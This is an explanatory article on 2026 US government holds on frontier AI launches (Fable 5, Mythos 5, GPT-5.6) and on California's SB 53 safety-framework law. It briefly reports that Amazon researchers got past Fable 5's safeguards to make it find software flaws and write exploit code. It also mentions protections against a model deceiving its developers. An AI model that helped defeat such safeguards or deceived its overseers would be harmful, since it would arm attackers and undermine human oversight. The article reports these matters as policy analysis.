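Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations defending against cyberattacks.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everybody. The department acted under export controls, which limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. This was the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model, according to another law firm's analysis, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

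The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its investors. The researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, they also got it to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

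Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, reached much the same conclusion after reviewing an analysis of the research. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes him as saying that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the order.

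The public evidence doesn't show that Fable 5 gave attackers anything new, though the government may have known something it didn't disclose. The government also had some reason to worry about even a minor jailbreak, because only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5.

Mythos 5 came back first, after the government allowed Anthropic on 26 June to offer it to more than 100 American institutions, as Albergotti and Smith reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

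By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Beyond this fix, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

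OpenAI complied and gave the model to about 20 partners while the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated it. The company also sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The general release began 13 days later, on 9 July, according to Quartz (2026). Altman said officials had raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve, but there is no public list of what the company changed.

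The government cited no power to compel OpenAI, so it is debatable whether the hold was voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the order against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. That is plausible, since OpenAI agreed to the limits two weeks after Anthropic, its main rival, lost two products overnight. But Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before that order.

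In July a White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases and that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies" (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's written statement that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" Fable 5, reported in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

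| Launch | Who held it up, and on what basis | Length | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard in the EU, 2023 | Irish regulator, under the GDPR | About a month | Privacy information and controls |
| Meta AI in Europe, 2024–25 | Meta, after regulators asked it to delay training under the GDPR | Nine months | Launched a text-only version not trained on EU users' data |
| Multimodal Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 in the EU | Meta, citing legal uncertainty | No known end | Excluded EU users in the licence |
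| Fable 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department, under export controls | 19 days offline | New classifier, and promises of government access |
| Mythos 5, 2026 | The same order | 14 days until a partial return | Limited access to approved American organisations at first |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | White House request | 13 days | Resolved officials' concerns, with no details published |

Neither company's safety framework explains these two American holds. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold. Both companies had decided their models were fit for wide release, and a government changed the outcome within days. OpenAI also cited uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release, but Altman called the limited preview "bad news" in his announcement.

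None of the four Big Tech companies is publicly known to have faced a similar hold. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that Google and Microsoft had agreed in May to let the Commerce Department test powerful models.

### Power without published rules

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, criticized these holds, warning that restricting American models could undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that officials were choosing who got access company by company, with no law or oversight. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and let courts review the decision. Anthropic also said the government should be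 able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

The government still hadn't published its voluntary testing framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CNBC's sources said in July that companies would need the government to approve which partners get early access to new models. If the sources are right, a restricted launch after 10 September, such as Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon, could reflect an undisclosed official request.

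Future holds may also be invisible to outsiders, because a company that plans for them will still launch on schedule. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), written for the law firm's clients, advises developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access in their release plans.

US government requests can make a company look as if it is breaking its promises. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relays a report that the White House asked the two companies in September to hold models back from British testers until it had made sure American systems were secure. An American company that now gives UK AISI late access, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, may be doing what its own government asked.

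### How California turned promises into duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

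The law also sets a deadline, which the White House and Seoul commitments did not. A company must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the model. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. If Google published nothing equivalent by the day it released Gemini 4 Carbon, it may have broken the law as well as its promises, assuming the model was large enough to be covered.

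California's SB 53 doesn't define how dangerous a model must be before a company has to withhold it. Each company sets its own thresholds, and the law requires it to follow what it wrote. This gives companies a reason to promise less, for example by committing only to "consider" a pause. A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document, as Anthropic did when it published a compliance framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

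Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In 2022 Google's parent company took in that much about every two minutes. Bad publicity from a court case would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

In the best-known accusation so far, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk for cyberattacks. The group argued that the framework therefore required protections against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that those protections were needed only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

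The dispute shows that an ambiguous sentence in a framework, which already made a company harder to criticise before 2026, can now also serve as a legal defence. California doesn't appear to have announced a penalty against any company under SB 53.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The European Commission gained the power to fine them for violations a year later.

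### Separating the law from the promise

A company that publishes a safety report on launch day in 2026 may only be obeying the law. Legal duties also complicate some of the best evidence that safety frameworks change launches. When OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, it cited a framework that California law could by then require it to follow. Claude Opus 4 is clearer evidence because in May 2025, before either the European or the Californian duties applied, Anthropic added the safeguards its policy required.

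Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on launch day, 1 August 2025, one day before the EU's duties took effect. It also published its Gemini 3 Pro card on launch day that November, six weeks before SB 53 took effect. Neither law strictly required those cards, though Google could anticipate both. Google's promises can't explain the improvement in its reporting by themselves either, because they were already in force when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report.

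A better test would include companies that made no promises. Suppose companies that signed the Seoul commitments published on time for 60% of their launches in 2025 and 95% in 2026, while similar companies that hadn't signed went from 20% to 90%. The law would probably account for most of the rise in both groups. The promise could account for at most the 40-point gap in 2025, and perhaps for none of it if the more open companies were the ones that signed. In practice, the second group would be very small because so many of the leading Western developers signed.

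Another way to separate the effect of the law from that of company promises is to look at models just below the legal cutoff, which the promises may cover even though the law doesn't. If many companies tested models thoroughly above the cutoff but barely at all below it, the law would be the more likely reason for the tests. Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1, which was probably below the cutoff, without structured tests for dangerous capabilities, but a single launch is weak evidence.

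Comparing launch dates across countries can help show whether voluntary commitments or local law caused a delay. Such comparisons are less useful for reports, which anyone can read online. The voluntary commitments apply worldwide, so a company that considers a model too dangerous should delay it everywhere, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. Bard was delayed only in some countries, which suggests that local law was the cause.

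Congress could unintentionally create the most informative test of whether companies keep their promises. In June 2026 a bipartisan draft bill proposed temporarily overriding certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If a bill like that suspended SB 53 and no federal duty replaced it, American companies would again be bound mainly by their own promises for models they didn't offer in Europe. Researchers could then see whether companies still published the reports on launch day.
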